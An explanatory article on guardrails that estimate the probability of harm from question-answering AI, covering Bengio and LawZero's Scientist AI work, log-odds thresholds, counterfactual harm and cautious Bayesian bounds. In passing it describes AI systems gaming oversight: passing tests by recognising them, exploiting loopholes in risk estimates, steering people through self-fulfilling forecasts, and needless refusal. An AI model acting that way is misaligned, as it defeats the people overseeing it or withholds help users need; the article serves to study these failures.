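# Guardrail AI for question-answering systems: estimating the probability of harm and withholding answers above a threshold

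## What the guard does and where the idea comes from

A guardrail for a question-answering AI checks each draft answer before the user sees it. An answering model writes the draft. The guard, which may be a separate model or another call to the same one, estimates how likely the draft is to lead to harm, and if the estimate reaches a limit, the user gets no answer. AI companies already run simple versions, mostly classifiers that they train on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. The most formal treatment comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. In their papers from 2024 to 2026, the guard's score has to be an actual probability that a particular harm will happen.

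### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. Before then, the designers must have chosen a harm event, H, and a threshold, θ, say 5%. H is a statement about the world that will turn out either true or false, such as "somebody breathes in a dangerous amount of gas from mixed cleaning products."

The answering model drafts a reply to the question. Before the user sees the draft, the guard reads it and estimates the probability that H happens if it is shown. Ordinary program code releases the draft if this estimate is below θ. Otherwise, it withholds the draft, and the user sees a refusal or some substitute. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the system outputs a special symbol, "noprediction", which can trigger a safe fallback. The measure used there is how much releasing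 the answer raises the probability of H above its level if the system stays silent, rather than the plain probability of H. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions another option, passing the job to a simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds.

Designers can choose what the guard reads. A guard that scores only the question can stop a request before the answering model runs, which saves computing time. But it has to predict the reply, and the cleaning question has at least two very different ones: a warning about what to keep apart, or directions for making as much gas as possible. A guard that scores only the answer avoids this problem, but many answers can't be judged without the question. "Yes, about twenty minutes," for example, could be about cooking pasta or about something dangerous. A guard that reads the question and answer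 together has the most information, but it takes more computing time and adds more delay. The guard in the 2026 paper works this way, reading the proposed answer along with the context of the question and, optionally, a history of earlier questions.

Developers also train the answering model itself to refuse certain requests, by giving it examples. One network then both judges the risk and writes the answer, without producing a probability anyone can inspect, and a company that decides the model is too strict will usually have to retrain it. With a guard, the company can change θ in a line of code. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues classify guards as "AI control", meaning outside constraints on a system that may not have good values, as opposed to "alignment", the attempt to build the values in. They want the guard as a second layer on top of whatever safety training the answering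 model already has. However, a guard doesn't change the answering model, so anyone who steals the model or finds a way to query it directly gets everything the guard would have withheld.

### What the number means

To see where a figure like 3% could come from, suppose that the guard in the cleaning-products example has two theories about who is asking. The user is either a householder who wants to know what to keep apart or a person who wants to make the gas. The guard starts by giving these theories probabilities of 99% and 1%. The user has asked which mixture fills a room fastest, and suppose that a person who wants the gas is eleven times as likely as a householder to use this wording. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by how likely the wording is under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The ratio is 99 × 1 to 1 × 11, or 99 to 11, which gives 90%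 for the householder and 10% for the person who wants the gas. These updated probabilities, which a Bayesian reasoner gives to competing theories after seeing the data, are called the posterior.

Suppose the draft would lead to a poisoning 1% of the time if the householder is asking, through carelessness, and 21% of the time if the other person is asking. The guard's overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%. With θ at 5%, the guard releases the draft. A more cautious guard might use the 21% and withhold the draft, because the theory that the other person is asking is still plausible enough to worry about. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a careful version of this approach.

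The same 3% is often expressed as odds or log-odds. The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, so 3/97, or about 0.031. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about −3.48. A rise of three percentage points changes the log-odds more when the risk is small than when it is near 50%. Going from 3% to 6% adds 0.72, while going from 50% to 53% adds only 0.12. Doubling a rare risk is therefore a big step on this scale, which suits a guard for harms that ought to be rare. The 2026 paper measures the effect of an answer in log-odds.

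A guard could return 3% and be badly wrong. One test is calibration. A guard's scores are calibrated if about 10% of the cases scored 10% turn out to be harmful, and likewise for other values. Checking this takes many cases, because a single answer that leads to a poisoning, or doesn't, is compatible with almost any probability.

A calibrated guard can still fail to distinguish harmful drafts from harmless ones. Suppose it gives exactly 3% to each of a thousand drafts, of which about 30 will lead to harm. With θ at 5%, the guard releases all thousand, and the 30 harmful answers are missed harms. With θ at 2%, it withholds all thousand, and the roughly 970 harmless answers are needless refusals. Designers can use calibrated scores to estimate how many of each error a given θ will produce, but the guard can separate the two groups only if it scores harmful drafts higher than harmless ones.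 Withholding all thousand may also prevent fewer than 30 harms, since some users would have found the recipe elsewhere.

### How answers alone can do harm

All of this assumes that an answer can hurt somebody. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, explain in the 2025 paper that even a system that only answers questions affects the world indirectly, because people use its answers to decide what to do. If it gets a drug dose wrong, for example, a patient may take the wrong dose.

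Correct answers can be worse, as when the system gives a working recipe for a weapon. A determined user can also ask the system what to do next toward a goal of their own, carry out the advice, report what happened, and ask again. The 2025 paper warns that this loop turns a system with no goals into something that behaves like an agent (an AI that pursues goals by acting) with no guard.

Harm can also build up in conversation. Bengio and colleagues point to sycophancy, the tendency of today's chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, which can reinforce dangerous beliefs or plans in psychologically vulnerable users. One of their worked examples is a guard for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to a number of initially healthy users. They expect such harm to require many replies over a long period, each of which gets past the guard and makes the user a little more vulnerable.

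The risks described so far don't depend on the answering system having aims of its own. If it does have aims, its answers also become a way of steering people. Even an innocent-sounding aim can create a risk. A system that sought to maximize the long-run accuracy of its predictions would have a reason to interfere with the world to make it more predictable.

A subtler problem arises when a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. For example, a widely trusted system might be asked whether a certain bank will fail this month. If it answers 95%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it answers 1%, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast looks good afterwards, so something other than accuracy must determine which one the system gives, and a system with a hidden aim could pick the forecast that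 serves it.

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose asking the question in an imagined setting where the output affects nothing, for example because it is deleted at once. A second copy of the system then judges whether showing the answer to people would do harm, without altering the first copy's estimate. The 2026 paper allows forecasts that take their own effects into account, but leaves the choice between several self-fulfilling forecasts to program code with explicit rules that people can audit. One such rule is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of H. Both methods still leave some judgment about consequences in the system, but in a place where people can inspect it.

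A question that contradicts itself leaves the same kind of gap. The probability of y given x is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of x. If x is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any number fits. The 2025 paper proposes that the guard detect and reject such questions, so that a hidden aim cannot influence which number is chosen.

### From oracles to Scientist AI

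Worries of this sort are older than chatbots. Researchers who wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, used the word "oracle" for a system that only answers questions. Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this debate took place. The oracle was more modest than other designs, such as the "genie", which carries out its owner's wishes, and the "sovereign", which acts on goals of its own.

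In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the fullest early analysis of the oracle. A superintelligent system might direct the future according to flawed goals, and they examined whether restricting it to answering questions would help. They found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. They criticized methods of control, including physical isolation ("boxing"), and considered which questions might be safe to ask. They also considered whether the oracle could manipulate its keepers, which is a problem for any box with human keepers.

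In Bengio's 2024 proposal, the oracle instead checks what another AI is about to do, and the system would decline any candidate output that is too likely to violate a safety constraint. The overall plan comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, who had proposed AI systems with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what is unacceptable, and a verifier that checks actions against that specification. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues focus on the verifier. They treat harm as a yes-or-no event and study how to bound its probability when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct.

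*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio's plain summary of the same work, begins its case for a guard with the weakness of testing. Tests before release are spot checks. A system can pass them and still be dangerous because conditions in use differ from those in the test, attackers think of things the testers didn't, or the system recognizes the test and behaves well during it. A guard checks each case as it comes up. This argument seems right, though the guard also has to be tested. Bengio acknowledges that much was missing in 2024. The experiments used toy settings, small enough to do the Bayesian calculations exactly. His list of open problems includes avoiding massive overcaution, turning a safety rule in everyday language into something that can be assigned a probability, and keeping the supervised AI from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk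 estimate.

The Scientist AI paper of February 2025 describes a kind of system that might estimate the probability of harm. Scientist AI would explain data and give honest probabilities, without pursuing goals. It has a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It would keep no memory from one question to the next. Bengio and colleagues see it as a tool for scientists and for building safer AI, and as a guard. Because safety rules in ordinary language are vague, the guard would first work out a rule's plausible readings. It would then estimate the probability that an output violates at least one of those readings, and reject the output if that probability is above the threshold. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models to the task, though they admit these models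 are not perfectly reliable.

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero had been incubated at Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded. BetaKit reports that in 2026 LawZero secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments to pay for more researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin.

LawZero's formal paper followed in the middle of 2026. It centers on the Predictor, a component that returns probabilities. The Predictor both answers the user's questions and supplies the guard's estimates of harm. Its training data distinguishes "someone claimed that X" from "X is true". If a thousand web pages recommend a useless remedy, a model that learns by imitation may recommend it too. The Predictor should instead treat the pages as a thousand claims to be explained, and judge separately whether the remedy works. This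 distinction matters for a guard because it has to estimate whether harm will happen, and what people usually say about the danger is only evidence.

Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after its answers go out. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with older work on oracles, which tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They want to contain the training itself, so that the system is unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. The main theorem is that, under the paper's assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a Predictor whose answers add too much risk of harm even with the guard in place.

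The paper gives requirements for converting raw text into labeled claims and facts, but no finished algorithm, and it says that several of its premises still need empirical testing. In its announcement, LawZero (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and excludes deliberate human misuse and one-off honest mistakes. The paper also excludes adversarial questions, which users write to trick the system. The person who wants to fill a room with gas falls under these exclusions. A good guard might well catch the request, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

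## What counts as harm, and why it is compared with saying nothing

The harm event H has to turn out either true or false. This rules out "this answer is harmful", because people could agree on everything that happened after an answer and still disagree about whether it was harmful. H could instead be "Somebody goes to hospital this week after breathing gas from mixed cleaning products". By the same test, Bengio and colleagues reject "Red is the best color" in their 2026 paper but accept "Yoshua prefers the color red".

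Turning a worry into a statement of this sort requires decisions that data can't settle, such as whether to count a bad headache or only a hospital visit. The paper calls the choice of H a normative decision that humans should make, and leaves open whether designers will choose well. In its mental-health example, H covers only "initially healthy" users. This excludes anyone who was already ill when they opened the chat, so a guard with this H would give no weight to the death of a user who arrived suicidal. The example is meant to illustrate slow manipulation, and it does that well, but a company that copied it into a real product would be making a harsh choice, perhaps without noticing.

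Defining harm as a yes-or-no event also ignores severity. If H is "at least one person dies", an answer that leads to one death can get the same score as an answer that leads to a thousand. Designers could define several events and give each its own threshold, strict for mass death and looser for a hospital visit. The category labels that trained classifiers use, such as "self-harm", don't solve this because they describe a text's subject rather than what happens afterwards.

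Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of the harm event H that could withstand an AI searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem. They think their definition can be rougher because training never rewards the Predictor for avoiding H, which is used only in the guard and the safety analysis. This argument is less reassuring if a different model writes the drafts and its developers train it on which drafts get past the guard.

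### Two estimates for each draft

For each draft, the guard in the 2026 paper estimates the probability of H twice, once supposing that the system releases the draft and once supposing that it outputs "noprediction". Call these p₁ and p₀. Both estimates use the same context. The guard converts each to log-odds and subtracts:

increase = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)), or zero if this is negative.

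The guardrail withholds the draft if the increase in the probability of H reaches θ. A draft that lowers that probability or leaves it unchanged scores zero.

The paper treats releasing the draft as an intervention, so the guard estimates what would happen if the output were set by hand. Suppose a hospital's records show that patients die more often when their doctors have just received an answer about antidotes. Doctors ask about antidotes when a patient has swallowed poison, so the answers and the deaths go together even if every answer helps. A guard that relied on this correlation would withhold the answers. A guard that treats the release as an intervention estimates what would happen to the patient with the answer and without it. Setting the output can change the guard's estimates of later events, but not of past ones. In the cleaning-products example, both estimates use the wording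 of the question as evidence about who is asking, but neither uses the release of the draft as such evidence.

Comparing the two estimates also excludes background risk. In a large city, somebody may well breathe gas from cleaning products this week whatever the system does. If the probability of that is 20%, a guard that limits the plain probability of H to 5% would withhold every answer, including a pancake recipe. The comparison gives the recipe a score of zero because the recipe doesn't change the probability of H.

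### Ratios and probabilities

Subtracting log-odds gives the logarithm of the odds ratio. If an answer raises the probability of H from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, the odds almost exactly triple, so the increase is ln 3, or about 1.10. If another answer raises the probability from 10% to 25%, the odds also triple, from 1/9 to 1/3, and the increase is again 1.10. No threshold on this scale can separate the two answers, yet over a million separate occasions the first would add two harm events and the second would add 150,000.

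The table below compares a limit of 1 on the increase in log-odds with a limit of 5% on the plain probability of H, the kind of limit Bengio and colleagues used in 2024. The figures are made up.

| Probability of H if the system is silent | Probability of H if it answers | Increase in log-odds | Limit of 1 on the increase | Limit of 5% on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 1.10 | withhold | release |
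| 10% | 25% | 1.10 | withhold | withhold |
| 40% | 55% | 0.61 | release | withhold |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | release | withhold |
| 20% | 8% | 0 | release | withhold |

Treating the first two rows alike makes sense if H is a catastrophe that ought to be almost impossible. Nobody would want to wait until a single answer pushed the probability of a mass poisoning above 5%. Such a catastrophe also tends to need many steps. If ten answers each triple the odds, the probability rises from 1 in a million to about 5.6%. Each answer adds less than four percentage points but raises the log-odds by 1.10. Log-odds also suit a limit on the total increase from all answers released during a deployment.

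For mild or common harms, the same scale gives odd results. Advice on how to start jogging might triple a small risk of a sprained ankle, but withholding it would be silly. The answer in the third row adds fifteen percentage points and is allowed. Lowering the limit to 0.5 would block it, but would also block any answer that raises a risk from 1 in a million to 1.7 in a million. Checking whether a guard can distinguish those two risks would take many millions of cases. For mild or common harms, a limit on the difference in percentage points seems a better guide, and designers could use both limits. How strict each should be depends on how bad each kind of error is.

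Log-odds become infinite at 0% and 100%, so the 2026 paper replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor, and does the same near 100% with a ceiling. If the floor is 1 in 100,000, then 1 in a million and 3 in a million both become 1 in 100,000, the calculated increase is zero, and the guard releases the first answer in the table after all. Designers therefore decide which risks are too small to count when they set the floor.

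### When silence does harm

The comparison treats silence as the safe baseline. Bengio and colleagues say their framework assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative option and that little happens when the system does so. They say the threshold needs a separate analysis where silence carries risks of its own.

Silence can be harmful in a medical emergency. A parent writes that a child can't breathe properly after a bee sting, and asks how to use the injector in the drawer. Let H be the event that the child dies or suffers permanent injury, and suppose its probability is 20% if the system is silent and 8% if it answers (the last row of the table). The limit on plain probability withholds an answer the parent urgently needs, while the comparison releases it. The definition therefore works when silence is harmful, as long as H covers the harm and the guard's estimate of the probability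 of H under silence is about right.

That estimate depends on what the user sees in place of the answer. Suppose the refusal tells the parent to call an ambulance and links to an official video, lowering the probability to 6%. The same draft now scores 0.31, so a strict guard might withhold it. If the draft and the refusal are the only choices, withholding it is correct. But a reply with both the phone number and the instructions might be better than either, and the guard has no way to obtain one. The guard also gives a draft no credit for reducing risk. A draft that lowers the risk from 20% to 8% scores zero, and so does one that lowers it only to 19%. The whole-deployment limit has the same flaw. It compares the system with one that never answers anything, so a system that never answered would pass perfectly.

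Questions about suicide are harder because the guard has less information about the effect of withholding an answer. Someone who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous might be a careful parent, or might be thinking of killing themselves. For a person in crisis, a draft that states an amount could raise the risk, while a draft that asks whether they are safe and offers a crisis line could lower it. A bare refusal might have no effect, or it might feel like another rejection and send them to a worse source. The guard has to estimate the effect of the refusal on that person, and knowing that the topic is dangerous helps very little with this. Developers seldom learn what happened to people whose questions were refused.

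In computer security, the same answer can help both defenders and attackers. Suppose an administrator at a hospital asks how attackers exploit a flaw in its server software, and that 95% of the people who ask this are defenders and 5% are attackers. Let H be a break-in to the network that the person wants to protect or attack. For defenders, the answer lowers the probability of a break-in from 10% to 4%. For attackers, it raises the probability from 30% to 60%. Overall, the probability is 11% if the guard refuses and 6.8% if it answers, so it releases the answer, even though refusing would look more careful.

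Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a general argument against assuming that refusal is harmless. They consider a model that can produce any finite text and a rule that no algorithm can check correctly for every text, such as certain rules about what a program does when run. They prove that a guard that blocks every text breaking such a rule must also block infinitely many permitted texts. If it wrongly blocked only finitely many, listing them as exceptions would produce an algorithm that checks the rule correctly for every text, which is impossible. The theorem doesn't measure how often a real guard errs, and a guard may still be accurate in ordinary use. They also argue, on ethical rather than mathematical grounds, that nobody should presume blocking more is safer, because some of the blocked texts may be warnings or remedies.

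### Better or worse than what?

Per hundred questions, the security answer prevents 5.7 break-ins among the defenders but causes 1.5 among the attackers' targets, who are different people. The guard's comparison measures only the net effect, a reduction of 4.2 break-ins.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a medical version. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. A second treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are the same, but one in ten patients given the second treatment is killed by it and would have lived without it. Doctors prefer the first treatment, which kills nobody. If H is the patient's death, however, a guard would give a score of zero to an answer recommending either treatment.

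Richens and colleagues separate such cases by comparing how each person fares with how they would have fared under a default action. They define harm as the average loss and benefit as the average gain, and prove that the net effect is the benefit minus the harm. Both treatments save a net 30 patients in a hundred, but one saves 30 and kills none, while the other saves 40 and kills 10. A decision-maker can then give the harm extra weight. For the security question, designers would release the answer unless they counted a break-in they cause as more than 3.8 times as bad as one they prevent. Richens and colleagues also applied the method to a model of drug doses learned from randomized trial data, and found significantly less harmful doses that worked just as well.

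This takes more than outcome statistics, because no patient both takes a treatment and goes without it. The guard would need a causal model of who would have been harmed anyway. Scientist AI is supposed to learn causal models, so it might be able to do this, but the 2026 definition doesn't require it. Designers could try to write causation into H, as in "somebody breaks into a network because of this answer". That event is impossible if the system gives no answer, so p₀ falls to the minimum value the designers set, and the increase in log-odds depends heavily on that value. A limit on the plain probability works better for an H like this.

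The default doesn't have to be inaction. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent doctor with standard clinical practice. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern propose that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of well-being, which people may disagree about. In one example, an AI system reads brain scans more accurately than humans overall but misses a tumor that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with what a human reader would have achieved, while the hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system. On this account, failing to act can also cause harm, as when someone promises to water a neighbor's plants and doesn't.

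Withholding answers is a sensible default for a question-answering system if nobody relies on it. This default is harder to defend once a clinic has closed its telephone line and sent its patients to the chatbot, because a refusal then leaves them worse off than when they could call a nurse.

Beckers and colleagues also discuss a case that is awkward for any comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A military drone bombs a refugee camp, killing everyone in it, just before a rebel group would have done the same. The drone still seems to have harmed the refugees, even though they would have died anyway. Similarly, if a user would quickly find a poison recipe elsewhere, releasing it hardly changes the probability of H, and the guard lets it through. This is reasonable for a guard meant to prevent harm rather than assign blame, since withholding the recipe would prevent almost nothing.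 But if ten companies run similar chatbots, each guard can score the recipe near zero because the other nine chatbots would supply it, even though the ten together could have kept it from the user.

### Answers that change what they predict

The comparison also helps with forecasts that affect their own outcome, like the forecast about the bank. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing if the system says nothing or forecasts anything below 20%, and a 90% chance if it forecasts 20% or more, because depositors panic. The 2026 paper requires a forecast that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of releasing it. Both 5% and 90% meet this requirement. But if H is the failure of the bank, releasing the 90% forecast raises the log-odds of H by about 5.1, while releasing the 5% forecast leaves them unchanged, so the guard withholds the 90% forecast. If H is unrelated to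 banks, the guard does not help choose between the forecasts, and the audited rules in the surrounding program determine the choice.

Sometimes no forecast is accurate once people react to it. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app puts the chance of a traffic jam at 50% or more, which cuts the chance to 10%. With any lower forecast they take the road and the chance is 80%, so every number the app could show is wrong. The paper allows the program to pick the number with the smallest error, which here is just under 50%, about thirty points too low. A reply that gave both the 10% and 80% figures and explained the difference would be more useful to a driver, but it would no longer be a single probability.

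### Words with several readings

Suppose the designers write H as "a user comes to serious harm from medical advice". "Serious" could mean only death or permanent injury, could also include any hospital stay, or could extend to lasting distress. If the guard gives these readings probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a draft has a 0.1%, 1% and 20% chance of causing harm under each respectively, the average weighted by these probabilities is about 2.4%. A guard with a limit of 5% therefore releases the draft.

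The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues is stricter because it counts a violation of any reasonable reading as harm. In the example, the draft has a 20% chance of violating at least one reading, so the guard withholds it. The 2026 paper's approach is milder. The Predictor should not confidently rule out the intended reading, and a dangerous reading raises the harm estimate only in proportion to its probability.

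Checking every reading protects against a guard that relies on the wrong one. But adding a reading can raise the score but never lower it, so a guard with a long enough list could withhold almost any answer. Somebody has to decide which readings are reasonable, and that is again a value judgment, which more data won't settle. Hospital records can show whether a patient stayed overnight, but not whether an overnight stay is serious. Bengio and colleagues say that Scientist AI is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth. This is a good reason to write "hospital stay" into H instead of "serious".

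### Harm that nobody records

Even a clearly defined H can go wrong if the guard learns about it from faulty records. Suppose a company records a poisoning whenever a hospital reports one. Its data then fit both the theory that an entry appears when somebody is poisoned and the theory that an entry appears when a hospital files a report. As long as every poisoning leads to a report, both theories predict the same entries, so no amount of data changes their relative probability.

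Then a hospital fails to report a poisoning. Only the theory about reports predicted the missing entry, so Bayes' rule shifts probability toward it. According to the 2024 paper, this shift may be dramatic. A guard that follows it becomes better at predicting its records but worse at predicting harm. It may then release an answer that tells a poisoned person to stay away from doctors, because no report would follow.

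Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy. A cautious guard consults every sufficiently plausible theory, not just the most probable one. As long as the records have never failed, a guard with a low enough plausibility cutoff will very probably consult both theories. If tampering with the records also counts as harm under the theory about real poisonings, the guard can block the first answer that would lead to tampering. But this protects only records that have worked so far, and those records may never have included harm from silence. When somebody follows a recipe from the chatbot and ends up in hospital, investigators can find the conversation. If somebody dies after a refusal, there may be nothing to connect the death with the answer they didn't get, and a guard trained on such records will underestimate the risk of refusing.

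## Estimating harm when the correct theory of the world is unknown

Even if every harm were recorded, a guard would usually have several theories that fit the records but give different probabilities of harm for the next answer. Bengio and colleagues (2024) illustrate this problem with an imaginary committee of wise people who must judge whether an action is safe. Each member has a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the available data equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which.

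A guardrail could average the probabilities of harm estimated under each candidate theory, weighting the theories equally. This works if most of the estimates are close to the one from the correct theory. If they aren't, the guardrail may approve a harmful answer. It could instead use the highest estimate. Assuming the correct theory is among the candidates, the true probability of harm can't exceed that estimate, so if the highest estimate is below the threshold, the true probability is too.

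Some theories fit the data much better than others. A guard that averages harm estimates across theories can weight each theory by its posterior probability. A guard that uses the worst estimate has to decide which theories to include, because someone can always invent a theory that predicts serious harm from a harmless action. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a blog post from February 2024, Bengio proposes rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts that it will cause major harm. He argues that if the correct theory predicts major harm, then at least one plausible theory does, so an action that no plausible theory rules out is safe.

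### The average and the worst plausible estimate

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and the draft answers yes. H is the event that the user is in hospital by the next day. The guard has three theories, with made-up figures:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of H if the guard releases the draft |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Mild interaction | 0.09 | 0.02 |
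| Severe interaction | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The averaging rule works as it did in the cleaning-products example: 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0077.

The cautious rule takes the highest harm estimate among the plausible theories, and the cutoff β determines which theories are plausible. The guard ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least β times the combined posterior of that theory and those ranked above it. "No interaction" always qualifies because it ranks first. The ratio for "mild interaction" is 0.09 out of 0.99, or about 0.091, and the ratio for "severe interaction" is 0.01 out of 1, or 0.01. With β at 0.05, the guard drops "severe interaction" and the cautious estimate is 0.02. With β at 0.01, it keeps all three theories and the estimate rises to 0.5.

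| Rule | Estimate | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0077 | release | release |
| Cautious, β = 0.05 | 0.02 | withhold | release |
| Cautious, β = 0.01 | 0.5 | withhold | withhold |

The average is the better forecast. If the posteriors are right, then over many unrelated questions like this one, about 0.77% of users will end up in hospital. But a chatbot's questions are often related. If a thousand users ask about the same two medicines, the average predicts 7.7 hospital stays, but the actual number will be about 1, 20 or 500, depending on which theory is correct. A company that could accept 8 hospital stays might not accept a 1% chance of 500, and the average doesn't distinguish between them.

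The cautious estimate is an upper bound on the probability of harm and need not be calibrated. For example, if the medicines don't interact, an estimate of 0.5 is five hundred times too high.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues returned to averaging. Their Predictor approximates the probability of H averaged over all the theories, and designers choose a conservative threshold to allow for errors. This guard can be stricter than the table suggests because it limits how much an answer raises the log-odds of H. If the average probability of H is 0.1% when the system gives no answer and 0.77% when it gives the draft, the log-odds rise by 2.05, so a guard with a limit of 1 would withhold the draft.

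### What the 2024 theorems guarantee

The theorems on the cautious approach are in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, published in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. All of the theorems assume that the guard starts with a list of theories, possibly infinite, and that the correct theory is on the list with a prior (its probability before any data) above zero. Below, T is the correct theory, Dₜ is the data after t observations, and x is the context, which for a question-answering system would be the question and the draft.

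Proposition 3.3 is for data in which every observation is an independent draw from the same unchanging source. The guard multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm estimate and picks the theory G with the largest product. It then uses G's own harm estimate. In the medicines example the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.005, so the guard picks "severe interaction" and its estimate is 0.5. According to the proposition, there is some number of observations N after which this estimate is never too low:

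P(H | x, T, Dₜ) ≤ P(H | x, G, Dₜ) for every t ≥ N.

The proof uses a theorem that J. L. Doob published in 1949, which implies that with enough independent data, the correct theory ends up with the highest posterior. If the guard then picks a different theory, that theory's posterior times its harm estimate must be at least as large as the same product for the correct theory. Since its posterior is smaller, its harm estimate must be higher than the correct theory's.

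The proposition gives no value for N, so designers can't tell when the guard has enough data. Chatbot data also aren't independent, since users react to the answers they have already received.

Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 drop the assumption of independence. Let δ be the chance of failure that designers accept, P(T) the prior of the correct theory, and Kₜ the set of theories that the guard keeps after t observations. Proposition 4.4 is that a small enough cutoff will probably keep the correct theory in the set forever:

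if β < δ × P(T), then with probability at least 1 − δ, T is in Kₜ for every t.

Proposition 4.5 follows at once, because the highest estimate in a set can't be lower than any estimate in it. Under the same condition, with probability at least 1 − δ,

For every t and every x, the probability of harm under the correct theory T, P(H | x, T, Dₜ), is at most the largest value of P(H | x, τ, Dₜ) among the theories τ in Kₜ.

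This holds from the first question on, not only after N, and it covers all questions together. A δ of 5% therefore means there is at most a 5% chance that the correct theory ever drops out of the set, not that the guard underestimates the probability of harm for one draft in twenty. If the theory does drop out, any number of later estimates may be too low.

### Why the correct theory rarely drops out

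Misleading data can lower the posterior probability of a correct theory. Suppose the correct theory is that half of all patients on a certain drug feel dizzy, and a rival theory puts the figure at 90%. Each theory starts with a probability of 50%. If the next patient is dizzy, the correct theory's probability falls to about 36% under Bayes' rule. If the patient is not dizzy, it rises to about 83%.

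Dividing 1 by the correct theory's posterior gives 2 at the start, 2.8 if the patient is dizzy, and 1.2 if not. Under the correct theory the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still (2.8 + 1.2) / 2 = 2. Bengio and colleagues prove that the expected value of this quantity never increases, whatever the rival theories and the data. The correct theory gives a low probability to any observation that would greatly lower its posterior, and because the theory is correct, such observations are rare.

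This quantity is like the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a share ever reaches twenty times its starting price is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, an investor could profit on average by buying the share and selling it at that price. Jean Ville published the general inequality in 1939. It implies that the probability the guard assigns to the correct theory has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior value.

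In general this limit can't be improved. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories that differ only about the first observation. The correct theory gives it a probability of, say, 5%, while the rival gives it 100%. Both theories then predict tosses of a fair coin. The first observation therefore has a 5% chance of occurring. If it does, and the correct theory started with a small prior, that theory's posterior drops to about a twentieth of the prior. It stays there because later tosses are equally likely under both theories.

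### How small the cutoff has to be

If the correct theory has a prior of 0.001 and designers accept a 5% chance of failure, β must be below 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The cutoff of 0.01 in the medicines example is 200 times too large. With β just under 0.00005, a guard whose leading theory has a posterior of 50% might have to consult about 10,000 other theories.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound, Proposition 4.3, which needs no cutoff. The bound is the largest product of posterior and harm estimate, divided by δ × P(T). For the medicines this gives 0.005 / 0.00005 = 100, which is uninformative because no probability is above 1.

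A prior of 0.001 is also generous. In his blog post, Bengio suggests writing theories as computer programs and halving the prior for each extra bit. A program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, would then have a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰, and β would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². He points out that published theories could be much shorter, because the guard could refer to them by something like a citation. If a reference to one of 100 million papers were enough, the prior might be about 1 in 100 million, and β would have to be below 1 in 2 billion.

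Designers can't check whether β is small enough, because that depends on the prior of the correct theory, and they don't know which theory is correct. They can only choose a very small β and accept that the guard will take some strange theories into account.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine, or "bandit", with ten arms. The agent playing it can see which of ten features each arm has. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and the actual reward varies around this average from one pull to the next. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory. The theories start out equally probable, and the agent updates their probabilities after every pull. It chooses arms at random but favors those with a higher expected reward.

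If a single reward is above a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the agent dies. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates cases where something the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasts 25 pulls unless the machine explodes or the guard forbids all ten arms.

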